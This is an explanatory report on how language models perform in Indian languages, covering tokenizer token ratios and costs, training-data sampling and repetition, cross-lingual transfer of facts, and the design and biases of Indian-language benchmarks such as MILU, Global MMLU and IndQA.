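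Newer tokenizers have lowered the ratios for most of the large languages. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, measured nine tokenizers on FLORES-200, a set of 2,009 sentences professionally translated into many languages. The first three columns of figures below come from their work. The last column comes from *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, which presents NPI-v1, a training corpus. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat made the corpus by machine-translating English documents, and counted its tokens with the tokenizer of Gemma-4, an open model from Google.

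| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 | 1.26 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 1.82 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| Telugu | 8.32 | 1.94 | 1.46 | 1.67 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.47 | 1.43 |
| Gujarati | 7.67 | 1.79 | 1.49 | 1.70 |
| Urdu | 4.36 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.43 |
| Kannada | 8.87 | 1.98 | 1.52 | 1.74 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 | 2.93 |
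| Malayalam | 8.94 | 1.95 | 1.62 | 1.69 |
| Punjabi | 7.92 | 2.62 | 1.54 | 2.34 |
| Assamese | 6.29 | 2.00 | 2.01 | 1.91 |
| Maithili | 4.88 | 1.76 | 1.64 | 1.56 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 | 4.92 |
| Kashmiri (Perso-Arabic) | 4.58 | 2.58 | 2.33 | 2.90 |
| Nepali | 4.77 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 1.45 |
| Sindhi (Perso-Arabic) | 3.98 | 1.71 | 2.02 | – |
| Sindhi (Devanagari) | – | – | – | 2.09 |
| Dogri | – | – | – | 1.71 |
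| Konkani | – | – | – | 1.73 |
| Manipuri (Bengali script) | 6.82 | 3.07 | 2.50 | – |
| Manipuri (Meitei Mayek) | – | – | – | 7.59 |
| Bodo | – | – | – | 2.17 |
| Sanskrit | 4.98 | 2.08 | 1.77 | 1.81 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 use the same tokenizer. Its ratio for Hindi is two thirds lower than that of GPT-4's tokenizer, but its ratio for Santali is slightly higher. Sarvam-30B, from the Indian company Sarvam, has the most even tokenizer of the nine, with no ratio above 2.50.

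All these ratios depend on the length of the translations as well as on the tokenizers, so a wordy translation raises the ratio and an omission lowers it. The Gemma-4 column isn't strictly comparable with the others because its documents contain code, formulas and web addresses that the translators were told to leave unchanged, which pulls the ratio towards 1. A fixed table of character substitutions converted the Manipuri text from Bengali script to Meitei Mayek. Manipuri's ratio of 7.59 probably means that Gemma-4's vocabulary has very few tokens in Meitei Mayek.

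High ratios also make a corpus look larger than it is. The Odia part of NPI-v1 has 320 billion tokens and the Hindi part has 149 billion, even though the Odia comes from slightly less English text (109 billion tokens, compared with 118 billion for Hindi).

Typing Indian languages in Latin letters used to avoid most of the extra tokens. Arimbur and colleagues found that with GPT-4's tokenizer, romanised text needed only 25% to 53% as many tokens as the same text in its own script. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the two versions need about the same number for most languages, and with Sarvam-30B's, the romanised version usually needs more. Odia is still an exception with Gemma-4, as the romanised part of NPI-v1 has a ratio of 1.56, about half that of Odia script.

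### What a high ratio costs

When a company charges the same price for every token, a text that takes twice as many tokens costs twice as much. Arimbur and colleagues calculated the monthly bill for an imaginary customer-support bot that handles 100,000 chats a month, each with 800 tokens of input and 400 of output in English. At GPT-4o's list prices in November 2026, the bot would cost 56,640 rupees in English, 89,145 in Hindi and 283,601 in Odia.

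The table below shows this for a single chat. The waiting times assume that the model writes 50 tokens a second, and the last column assumes GPT-4o's 1.23 tokens per English word.

| Language | Token ratio (GPT-4o) | Cost of a chat (rupees) | Time to write the answer (seconds) | Text that fits in 100,000 tokens, in English words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 0.57 | 8 | 81,000 |
| Hindi | 1.57 | 0.89 | 13 | 52,000 |
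| Marathi | 1.82 | 1.03 | 15 | 45,000 |
| Odia | 5.01 | 2.84 | 40 | 16,000 |
| Santali | 13.72 | 7.77 | 110 | 5,900 |

The extra tokens are a nuisance in Hindi. In Santali, the user waits nearly two minutes for an answer that takes eight seconds in English, and a report that runs to 10,000 words in English no longer fits in a single request once translated. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because services often include fixed English instructions in every request, and the token ratio doesn't apply to those.

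The choice of model affects cost more than the token ratio does. The same bot costs about 16 times as much on GPT-4o as on Sarvam 105B in English, and about 56 times as much in Odia. Arimbur and colleagues didn't compare the quality of the answers, so a buyer would have to test that before switching.

### Does a high ratio make a model less accurate?

Models tend to answer less accurately in languages with high token counts. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models on questions in five subjects, mainly in African languages. Accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 combinations of model and subject, although the link was statistically significant in only 24. Dawar, Karanth and colleagues (2026), in *IndicDBBench*, found a similar pattern in Indian languages when they asked models to turn questions about government data into database queries. Telugu questions took on average six times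 as many tokens as English ones in the models tested. Accuracy fell from 64.6% in English to 51.8% in Telugu, the largest drop of any language in the test. Across five Indian languages and Hinglish (code-mixed Hindi and English in Latin letters), the correlation between tokens per word and lost accuracy was 0.70, though this is based on only six data points.

A shortage of text could cause both the high token counts and the weak answers. A language with little text gets few merges in the tokenizer and little training in the model, so it would have both problems even if the token count did no harm. *The Token Tax* acknowledges this. Dawar and colleagues tried to separate the causes by also translating their questions into Arabic, Chinese and Korean. With the simpler of two prompting methods, and with hints about which tables and values to use, the models were 2.2 points less accurate in these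 languages than in English, and 10.4 points less accurate in the Indian languages. Dawar and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to the small amount of Indian-language text in training. Their test suggests that a non-Latin script isn't the main problem, but it is less informative about token counts, because Chinese and Korean probably have much lower token ratios than Telugu in these models.

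*AmchiBias* (Barbosa, Padó and Weeber, 2026) measured how strongly five models associated groups in Goa with stereotypes, in English and in Konkani, and how many tokens each model's tokenizer split the groups' names into. Models that split the Konkani names more than the English ones didn't show a larger difference in stereotype scores between the two languages (r = −0.013). This is only weak evidence against the idea that tokenization makes models perform worse in Indian languages, since a stereotype score doesn't measure accuracy and there were only five models. The tokenizer of one of them, IndicBERT-v1, did direct harm by deleting vowel signs, so the name of a fishing community, Nustekar, lost most of its syllables before the model processed it.

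Experiments that change only the tokenizer are better evidence. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers. They scored the models in bits per byte, the prediction loss divided by the length of the original text in bytes, so that the number of tokens doesn't distort the comparison. A lower score is better. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's sample made the score worse in all 31 languages, even though the model's training text stayed the same, so the tokenizer has an effect of its own.

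That effect seems to come largely from how much text the model is trained on. Regmi and colleagues trained small models on Nepali and English, using either the letters-only rule or the corrected one. For the same number of training tokens, the corrected tokenizer gave a 4.4% better Nepali score. But its tokens were longer, so its model had also been trained on about three times as much Nepali text. Training the letters-only model on the same text took 59% more computing and shrank the difference to 0.65%, which could be chance because there was only one run of each. Meister and colleagues likewise found that the link between low token counts and better scores mostly disappeared once they adjusted for the amount of training text.

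This suggests that a high ratio does the most damage when a developer has plenty of text but a fixed computing budget, as may be true for Hindi. If a language has so little text that the developer uses all of it anyway, a high ratio mainly raises the cost of computing. Neither experiment established an effect on the quality of answers to real questions, and the accuracy gaps that Dawar and colleagues found are probably due more to scarce training text than to tokenization.

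### Repairs

The simplest fix is a larger vocabulary, which leaves more room for Indian scripts. GPT-4o's has about 200,000 tokens, twice as many as GPT-4's. But a larger vocabulary doesn't always split Hindi into fewer tokens. Qwen2.5, a Chinese model with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, has a ratio of 4.43 for Hindi, while Mistral-Nemo has a ratio of 1.79 with 131,000. A larger vocabulary also makes the model bigger, because the model stores a list of numbers for every token. If each list has 4,096 numbers, 100,000 extra tokens add about 410 million parameters, or twice that if the model keeps a separate set of lists for its output. This is a large addition to a model of one or two billion parameters.

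Developers can also give Indian languages a bigger share of the vocabulary. In Sarvam-1, 73% of the 68,000 tokens are for Indian scripts, which lowers the Hindi ratio to 1.14. The tradeoff is that English takes 17% more tokens than with GPT-4o's tokenizer, and code and mathematics take 26% to 33% more than with Shravan's. The ratios are also high for languages the designers left out, at 7.41 for Urdu and 11.78 for Santali.

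A bigger share of the tokenizer's training sample can even make the model worse in the language it was supposed to help. Meister and colleagues built a tokenizer in which the languages with the least training text got the largest shares of the sample. Tamil got the largest share, and its score worsened by 0.267 bits per byte, the most of any language. The damage was about half as large when the model never trained on the same text twice. They suspect that there was too little Tamil text for the model to learn what all the new tokens meant. Including every language worked better. Training the tokenizer on all 31 languages instead of six improved the score in 30 of them, with no measurable harm to English. Meister and colleagues recommend starting with shares in proportion to the amount of text, and testing any other choice by training a model.

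The cheapest repair is to let words contain vowel signs. Regmi and colleagues trained pairs of tokenizers that differed only in this rule.

| Language | Tokens per word, letters only | Tokens per word, letters and marks | Extra tokens for English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.36 | 1.32 | 1.6% |
| Bengali | 4.73 | 1.50 | 2.2% |
| Nepali | 4.78 | 1.58 | 2.1% |
| Tamil | 6.85 | 1.77 | 2.2% |
| Malayalam | 7.48 | 2.11 | 2.4% |

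Half of each sample was in the Indian language, so a tokenizer for dozens of languages would gain less. Still, the Indian language improves a lot while English gets only slightly worse. GPT-4o's tokenizer already has the corrected rule, but Regmi and colleagues found the old one in 63% of the most-downloaded text-generating models they checked on Hugging Face. Anyone building a tokenizer for an Indian language should check which rule it uses before collecting more text.

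Another approach is to split words at grammatical boundaries, such as between stem and ending. Niyogi, Gaussier and Bhattacharya (2024), in *PARAMANU*, combined byte-pair encoding with a second method that is better at finding stems and endings. Ordinary byte-pair encoding cuts the Telugu word ādhārapaḍatāmu ("we depend") into four pieces, whereas their combined method keeps the stem ādhārapaḍa whole and splits off the ending. They built a separate tokenizer and model for each of five languages, so the languages don't compete for vocabulary, but there are five models to maintain.

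These repairs are easiest to make before a model is trained. For an existing model, developers can add tokens or replace ones it hardly uses. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model whose extended vocabulary reduced the average for eight Indian languages from 3.55 to 2.18 tokens per word. A larger extension of 64,000 tokens lowered the average further, but the developers rejected it because it required a second table of token parameters and gave worse results for one language.

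Shravan started from GPT-4o's tokenizer, removed the tokens for nine scripts, including Arabic, and gave 2,372 unused places in the vocabulary mostly to Indian scripts. Odia fell from 6.79 tokens per word to 4.13, while English and Hindi hardly changed. Urdu, Kashmiri and Perso-Arabic Sindhi presumably take more tokens, because they use the Arabic script. Shravan didn't train a model with the new tokenizer. A model has to learn each new token from text that contains it, and Odia text is scarce.

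## How scarce text becomes weaker answers

A model can answer a Tamil question poorly because it was trained on little Tamil text, because its parameters are shared with many other languages, or because the fact it needs appeared only in the English training text. Researchers have tested these causes separately.

### How much training each language gets

Developers rarely train on languages in the proportions in which they found the text. A widely used formula sets the shares instead:

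p_i = n_i^α / Σ_j n_j^α

The amount of text in language i is n_i, and p_i is the chance that the next piece of training text comes from that language. The developer chooses α. At α = 1, each language's share is proportional to its amount of text, and at α = 0 all languages get equal shares.

Suppose a corpus has 14,000 units of English and 11 of Hindi, which is roughly the ratio between FineWeb and FineWeb2. Hindi's share is then:

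- at α = 1: 11 ÷ (14,000 + 11) ≈ 0.08%
- at α = 0.3: 11^0.3 ÷ (14,000^0.3 + 11^0.3) = 2.05 ÷ (17.53 + 2.05) ≈ 10.5%

The lower α gives Hindi over 130 times as much training, but there are still only 11 units of Hindi text, so the model trains on the same text repeatedly. The number of passes is Hindi's share of the training times the total amount of training, divided by the amount of Hindi text.

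Repeated text is worth less than new text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that a few passes cost almost nothing compared with fresh text. Useful gains continued up to about 16 passes and then faded fast, and some models trained for 44 passes began to get worse partway through. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, a study of multilingual training, express the fading value as a formula:

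value = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(R − 1))) ÷ λ]

U is the amount of distinct text, R is the number of passes, and λ sets how fast repetition loses value. The last column below assumes λ = 1/15, an illustrative figure that caps the value at 16 times the original text. Total training is 14,011 units in every row.

| α | English share | Hindi share | Passes through the Hindi text | Hindi processed (units) | Value as new text (units) |
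|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.08% | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.7 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 8 | 93 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 97.3% | 2.7% | 35 | 382 | 159 |
| 0.3 | 89.5% | 10.5% | 134 | 1,469 | 176 |

Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.3 nearly quadruples the amount of Hindi training but adds only about 11% to its estimated value, and it cuts English training by 8%. A shorter run would need less repetition. With a tenth as much training, the model would go through the Hindi text about 13 times at α = 0.3, which is tolerable. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, where Hindi had less than 0.3% as much text as English, further Hindi training helped visibly less after many passes.

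The choice of α = 0.3 comes from *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), which introduced XLM-R, a model for 100 languages that learned by filling in hidden words. In trials on Wikipedia text, a higher α gave better results in English and French but worse ones in Swahili and Urdu, and 0.3 was the best compromise. XLM-R's final corpus had only 32 times as many English tokens as Hindi ones, partly because Conneau and colleagues took English from one crawl and the other languages from twelve. At that ratio, α = 0.3 repeats Hindi 11 times as often as English. A developer who uses the same setting on a modern corpus with 14,000 units of English and 11 of Hindi repeats Hindi 149 times as often.

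### Competition for room in the model

Conneau and colleagues also tested how many languages a model of fixed size can handle. They used XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy improved when they increased the number of languages from 7 to 15, especially in Swahili and Urdu, but fell in every language when they added more. The average was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. They called this decline the "curse of multilinguality". A wider model trained on 30 languages matched the one trained on 7, which suggests that the languages had been competing for parameters.

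Their Urdu results show why developers combine languages anyway. A model trained only on Urdu Wikipedia scored 57.3%, about the same as a model with no pretraining at all. One trained on Wikipedia in seven languages scored 62.3% in Urdu. With Common Crawl's larger body of text, the Urdu-only model reached 65.1% and the seven-language model 66.9%. Adding other languages helped less when there was more Urdu text. In English, the seven-language models scored one to two points below the English-only ones.

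Chang, Arnett and colleagues studied the tradeoff in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023) by training more than 10,000 small models covering 252 languages. Each model had 1 million to 1 billion tokens of text in a target language, and most also had text from ten other languages. The paper expresses the effect of the added text as an equivalent amount of target-language text.

| Text in the target language | Added text | Equivalent change in target-language text |
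|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | similar languages, best case | 33% more |
| 1 million tokens | dissimilar languages, best case | 22% more |
| 1 billion tokens | 1 billion tokens, largest models tested | 63% less |
| 1 billion tokens | 1 billion tokens, smallest models tested | 88% less |

By this measure, Bodo or Santali should gain from sharing a model, while Hindi, with more than 10 billion words, should lose. But Chang and colleagues found less harm in their larger models, and the largest had 45 million parameters. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, a current open model, has almost 700 times as many.

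Longpre and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters in 774 experiments. They fitted this formula to the results:

loss = L∞ + A × K^0.11 ÷ N^a + B × K^−0.04 ÷ D^b

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text per language. The other letters are constants. As K rises, the term with N grows slightly, because more languages must share the same parameters. The term with D shrinks slightly, because text in one language also helps the model learn the others. To cover four times as many languages without the model getting worse at any of them, a developer needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much training text in total, which is 32% less text for each language. Training takes about 3.8 times as much computation.

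So if the text existed, a developer could predict the resources needed to go from five Indian languages to twenty. The formula assumes equal amounts of training text in every language and doesn't account for training on the same text repeatedly, so its predictions are too optimistic for Dogri or Bodo. In large models, competition between languages for parameters probably explains only a small part of the gap between English and Indian languages. This competition matters more in a model small enough to run on a phone.

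### Reasoning, mathematics and code

A model can also apply what it learned in English to an Indian language, and skills seem to carry over better than facts. Some of the evidence comes from a method called the logit lens. A model processes text through a stack of layers and normally produces a word only after the last one. The logit lens applies that final step to an earlier layer to find the word the model would produce if it stopped there.

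Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, applied the same method to sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For words that carry most of the meaning, the middle layers were closest to English, and the word in the right language emerged only in later layers. Adjustments calculated from English text also steered the models' output more effectively than those calculated from text in the language in use.

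English probably has this role because it dominates the training text. *LinguaMap* (2026) reviews similar findings for Llama-2, which Meta trained mainly on English. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) cites work on models that were trained on Japanese and English and lean towards Japanese internally. A model answering in Tamil may also work through something close to English, but this is an inference, because Schut and colleagues tested no Indian language.

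*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined how models solve mathematics problems in 11 languages. Models that write out their reasoning have often reached the answer internally before they finish writing the steps. The study found strong signs of this hidden calculation in languages with plenty of text, but weaker signs in low-resource languages and on harder problems. In every language, the models' predictions developed much as they did in English. This suggests that a model has one method of calculation for all its languages but uses it less reliably in low-resource ones.

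Coding ability should carry over well too, because the program is the same whether the request is in Telugu or English. But the model still has to interpret the request, which may partly explain why models did worse on Telugu questions in Dawar and colleagues' test of database queries.

### The same fact in several languages

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models carry facts from one language to another. Its questions, such as who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German, come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, so a model probably learned each answer from text in a single language. Of the 384 questions, 64 came from Hindi Wikipedia, more than from any other edition.

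Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best of eight models, answered correctly in both the original language and another one in 41.6% of cases. When it was right in the original language, it was also right in another language 65.0% of the time. That figure was 78.6% for facts from Hindi Wikipedia, but 59.6% for facts from other editions when the question was in Hindi. The model was therefore less reliable at carrying facts into Hindi than out of it, which gave Hindi speakers less access to what it had learned from other languages.

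Goldman and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the original passage along with the question, and its success rate rose from 34.5% to 94.3%. The model could therefore read one language and answer in another, but it had trouble retrieving the fact from its own parameters. Without the passage, naming the fact's source language raised the rate to 41.4%, and adding the article's title raised it to 47.4%, so some of the missing facts were evidently in the model but hard to retrieve.

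Larger models got more facts right but weren't much better at transferring them between languages. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the transfer rate rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, then gained only about 7 points as the models grew fivefold. All the models in the study are now several generations old, so current ones may do better.

A newer test that includes Bengali confirms that good models can use a document in another language. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of Wikipedia articles, one in English and one in Bengali or another language. Only the non-English article contained the answer. The five larger models did about equally well whether the question was in English or the other language, while three models with 8 billion parameters did 12 to 18 points better when the question was in the same language as the answer. But when Ki and colleagues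 edited the English article to contradict the other one, models tended to follow the article in the language of the question, so a Bengali speaker and an English speaker could get different answers from the same two documents.

Tests of finished models can't rule out that a model learned a fact separately in both languages. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by editing the training text. They took an English model with 572 million parameters and continued its pretraining on Persian. For one version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that named the subject of any of their 500 test facts. The models then had to pick the right answer in Persian from five similar options.

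| Training | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| English only | 26.0% |
| English, then Persian without the subjects | 32.4% |
| English, then all the Persian text | 46.6% |
| English, then Persian with a similar amount of other text removed | 47.2% |

Training on Persian text that left out the subjects on the test produced only about a third of the improvement. The rest depended on Persian text about those subjects. The last row shows that removing text did no harm by itself.

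Facts about the Persian-speaking world carried over least well from English to Persian. Of the facts that the edited model knew in English, it got 41.5% of the general ones right in Persian, but only 25.0% of the Persian-related ones. The English-only model scored 29.2% on the same kind of Persian-related facts, so there was no sign of transfer. The subjects of general facts appeared a median of 196,000 times in the English text, compared with 284 times for the subjects of Persian-related facts. The model was small, and Persian is not an Indian language, although its script is close to Urdu's. Still, this is the clearest evidence that English training does little to help a model recall, in another language, facts that English writers rarely mention.

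In *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, Jain, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked language models the same 3,471 questions about India in several languages. Sarvam 30B, a model built for Indian languages, answered 48.7% correctly in English, 38.6% in Hindi and 33.2% in Tamil. Gemma 4 scored higher in Hindi (66.9%) than in English (62.2%), but slightly lower than English in Marathi (60.7%) and Gujarati (58.1%). The questions were machine-translated, and answers in the wrong language counted as errors, so not all of these differences reflect missing knowledge.

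Gemma 4's scores in six other languages, including Tamil, are hard to trust because they differ from one another by almost the same margin in every subject, and some don't match any whole number of correct answers. For example, its Assamese score on a set of 153 questions is 70.1%, but 107 correct answers would give 69.9% and 108 would give 70.6%.

### Mathematics in Tamil, facts about Tamil Nadu

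A model may answer a Tamil question about Tamil Nadu wrongly because it is weak in Tamil or because it knows too little about Tamil Nadu. *NaijaFacts* (2026) separated these two causes by asking models about Nigeria, Britain and the United States in English and in Nigerian languages. In English, the models scored 30 points lower on Nigeria than on the other two countries. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered scores by 22 to 24 points on Britain and the United States but by only 9 on Nigeria. The models already got most of the Nigerian questions wrong in English, so their scores had less room to fall.

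The same distinction explains how a model can solve a maths problem in Tamil but miss a fact about Tamil Nadu. The rules of algebra appear in many worked examples, mostly in English. The model can apply them to a new problem once it has interpreted the Tamil, and its answer is often just a number. The name of the stream that feeds a particular village reservoir may appear on two or three Tamil pages and nowhere in English. No general rule produces that name, so the model must have learned it from those few pages and be able to retrieve it from the wording of the question.

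A tester can narrow down the cause of weaker answers by asking the same questions in English, then in Tamil, then in Tamil with an English document that contains the answer.

| English | Tamil | Tamil with a document | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The model never learned the fact properly |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The model learned the fact but can't retrieve it from a Tamil question |
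| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The model's Tamil is too weak to interpret the question or express the answer |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The model learned the fact mainly from Tamil text |

If the model fails even when given a document, the most likely cause is Tamil's small share of the training data, and more Tamil text of almost any kind should help. If the model has never learned the fact, it needs training text on that subject, and the language of that text matters less. If it has learned the fact but fails to retrieve it, adding general text is less likely to help, but a search tool can get around the problem by supplying a document. If languages are competing for the model's parameters, scores would probably be lower in many languages at once, including English.

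### When more text isn't the answer

*NaijaFacts* found that models' accuracy on the United States and on Britain differed by at most one point in any language, even though Britain is much less prominent online. This suggests that accuracy doesn't depend only on the amount of text. But both countries may already have enough text, so the result is weak evidence about languages with almost none.

Script also affects how accurately models answer. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, asked 14 models in 13 languages which country a city, artist or festival belonged to. Swahili and Turkish have relatively little text, but the models' error rates in both were close to those in languages with more. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute this to the Latin alphabet, which both languages share with English. The models' errors also followed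 similar patterns in Hindi and Nepali, which are both written in Devanagari.

Their main result is less convincing. Llama-3-70B made errors on 2.4% of questions asked in the language of the country concerned and on 9.9% of those asked in other languages. But a model that guessed "India" whenever the question was in Hindi would also do well on the Indian questions. Oji and colleagues found that this kind of cue inflated scores in their own test, so they used similar answer options, such as several Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace.

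A related language can help a model more than a language with more text. In *BhashaSetu* (2026), a method for transferring what a model learned in one language to another reached an accuracy of 0.86 in Marathi when it started from Hindi, but only 0.61 when it started from English. Hindi and Marathi share both a family and a script, so this doesn't show which of the two matters. *One Instruction Does Not Fit All* (2026) helps to separate them. It measured how often software that matches texts by meaning ranked the right match first when the two texts were in different languages. The rate was 27.9% between Hindi and Marathi and 21.2% between Hindi and Tamil. It was only 19.9% among Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, which have separate scripts, so belonging to the same Dravidian family gave them no visible advantage.

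Larger studies disagree about how much a shared script matters. Longpre and colleagues trained models on pairs of languages and measured whether the second language sped up or slowed down learning in the first. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Sharing a script helped more than sharing a language family, although on average even a partner with the same script slowed learning slightly. Urdu did badly with every partner. Chang and colleagues found instead that similar grammar mattered most and that shared vocabulary added little. They used much smaller models and measured token overlap instead of comparing scripts directly. Both studies suggest that adding Hindi would help with Marathi or Nepali, but they give less guidance for a language as isolated as Santali.

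The quality of the text can matter as much as the amount. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) attributes the curse of multilinguality to limited model size and to training mixes that give too much weight to low-quality text, rather than to the number of languages. Giving too much weight to low-quality text is a particular risk with a low α, because raising Hindi's share from 0.08% to 10% also multiplies the influence of any spam and poor machine translation in the Hindi corpus, and the model trains on that corpus more than a hundred times.

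## Testing a model in Indian languages

Vaidya and colleagues found 14 early studies that had evaluated a language model in at least one Indian language. All but one covered at most the same 12 large languages, and most of their datasets were direct translations from English. Newer tests cover more languages and include more questions about India, but a model's score still depends heavily on the test. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 91 in Hindi on one benchmark, about 45% across 11 languages on another, and 35% on a third.

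### Translated, localised and Indian-written tests

A translated test has the same questions in every language, so if a model gets a chemistry question right in English and wrong in Tamil, the cause is either the model's Tamil or the translation. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2024) chose translation for *IndicGenBench* partly for this reason. They also point out that many small languages lack a source of clean text, such as a large Wikipedia, for writing new questions.

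But a translated question is still about the place it came from. MMLU, a very widely translated English benchmark, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including US history and US law. One asks what principle the US Supreme Court established in Marbury v. Madison. Translated into Hindi, that question measures how well a model can answer questions about American law in Hindi.

A localised test keeps the structure of the original questions but changes the names, currency and customs. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* cites work by Tomar and colleagues, who adapted school maths problems to different regions without changing the mathematics. Models' scores differed consistently between the original and adapted versions, so the setting affects results even in maths. Localising suits tests of skills like arithmetic, but not tests of legal knowledge, because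 a question about American law is still about American law after the dollars are changed to rupees.

Tests written in India draw on Indian exams or Indian experts. One question in the MILU benchmark asks what kind of waves FASTag, India's electronic toll system, uses. Another asks how much money small farmers receive under a central government scheme. These tests can measure local knowledge, but the questions usually differ between languages, so a low score in Odia could mean that the model is weak in Odia or that the Odia exams were harder.

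### Four benchmarks

| Benchmark | Size | Scheduled languages | Origin of questions | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicGenBench | about 73,000 test items | 19 (29 languages in all) | English and some Bengali and Telugu datasets, translated by professionals | Overlap with a reference answer |
| MILU | 79,617 questions | 10, plus English | Indian exams | Share of correct choices |
| Global MMLU | 57 subjects in 42 languages | Hindi, Bengali, Telugu, Nepali | MMLU, translated from English | Share of correct choices |
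| IndQA | 2,278 questions | 10, plus English and Hinglish | Indian experts | Points from a marking scheme |

IndicGenBench tests whether a model can write. Its five tasks cover summarising, translating and answering questions about a passage, sometimes with the passage in English and the question in an Indian language. For the question-answering tasks, a program compares the words in the model's answer with those in a reference answer:

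F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. If the reference is "Rajiv Gandhi" and the model writes "It was Rajiv Gandhi", precision is 2 ÷ 4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67, even though the answer is right. F1 is harsher on languages such as Telugu that attach endings to names, because a name with a different ending counts as a different word. For summaries and translations, IndicGenBench uses ChrF, which compares short runs of characters and so gives partial credit when only the ending differs.

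Verma, Khan and colleagues (2024) built *MILU* from questions in more than 1,500 Indian exams, many of them held by individual states. The 41 subjects include law, festivals and local history as well as science. Where a language had fewer than 100 questions in a subject, they had GPT-4o translate some from the English set. These translations make up 30% of the Indian-language questions overall, but under 1% in Hindi, 69% in Odia, 78% in Malayalam and 83% in Punjabi. The translated questions also come from Indian exams, so their subject matter is still Indian, but a model's Punjabi score is based mostly on machine-translated text.

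Each MILU question has up to four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. For open models, the testers computed the probability the model gave to each option and counted the most probable one as its answer. They couldn't get those probabilities from closed models, so they had those models write out their choice. Because the methods differ, small score differences between open and closed models are unreliable.

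In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) set out to improve the existing translations of MMLU and find out how Western its questions are. Professionals checked and edited the translations in 14 languages and volunteers contributed in 11 others, while 16 remained machine-translated. Annotators also read 2,850 of the English questions and judged that 28% needed knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. The share was 68% in the humanities but only about 3% in science and mathematics. Of the culture labels on these questions, 86.5% were Western and 4% were South Asian. The ranking of 14 models changed more when only the culture-dependent questions were used than when only the others were. A developer whose only benchmark is a translated MMLU should therefore report science and humanities scores separately.

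### How OpenAI chose the questions for IndQA

For IndQA, 261 Indian experts wrote difficult questions about subjects such as food, literature, religion and law. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) explains that each question has its own list of what a good answer should include or avoid, with points for each item. A model checks the answer against the list, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available.

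OpenAI tested each question on its own strongest models of the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only the questions that most of these models failed. This leaves room for future models to improve, but it distorts comparisons between current ones. Suppose models A and B each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the 30 questions that A got wrong, A scores 0%, while B gets about 21 right, or 70%.

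Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site, lists the launch scores:

| Model | IndQA score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.3% |
| Grok 4 | 28.5% |
| o3 | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 20.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.1% |

The selection of questions disadvantages OpenAI's models, so GPT-5's lead of 0.6 points over Gemini 2.5 Pro might have been larger on an unfiltered set. It also exaggerates progress between OpenAI's models, because OpenAI used GPT-4o in selecting all of the questions but GPT-5 in selecting only some. Because strong models failed these questions, GPT-5's score of 35% doesn't mean that it would fail two thirds of ordinary questions about India. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores across languages, because the questions differ.

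### The gap in 2024

In early 2024, models did much worse in Indian languages than in English on most tasks. PaLM 2-L, Google's largest model in the IndicGenBench tests, had an F1 score of 83.7 on English reading comprehension and averaged 69.3 across 12 Indian languages. Its summaries had ChrF scores of 41.1 in English and 21.2 in Indian languages, though ChrF scores aren't strictly comparable between scripts.

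PaLM 2-L had more trouble writing the smaller Indian languages than reading them. Its average score for translating from English fell from 56.9 for the larger Indian languages to 41.9 for the smallest, while its average for translating into English fell only from 68.2 to 62.6. A multiple-choice test would miss much of this weakness because the model never has to write a sentence.

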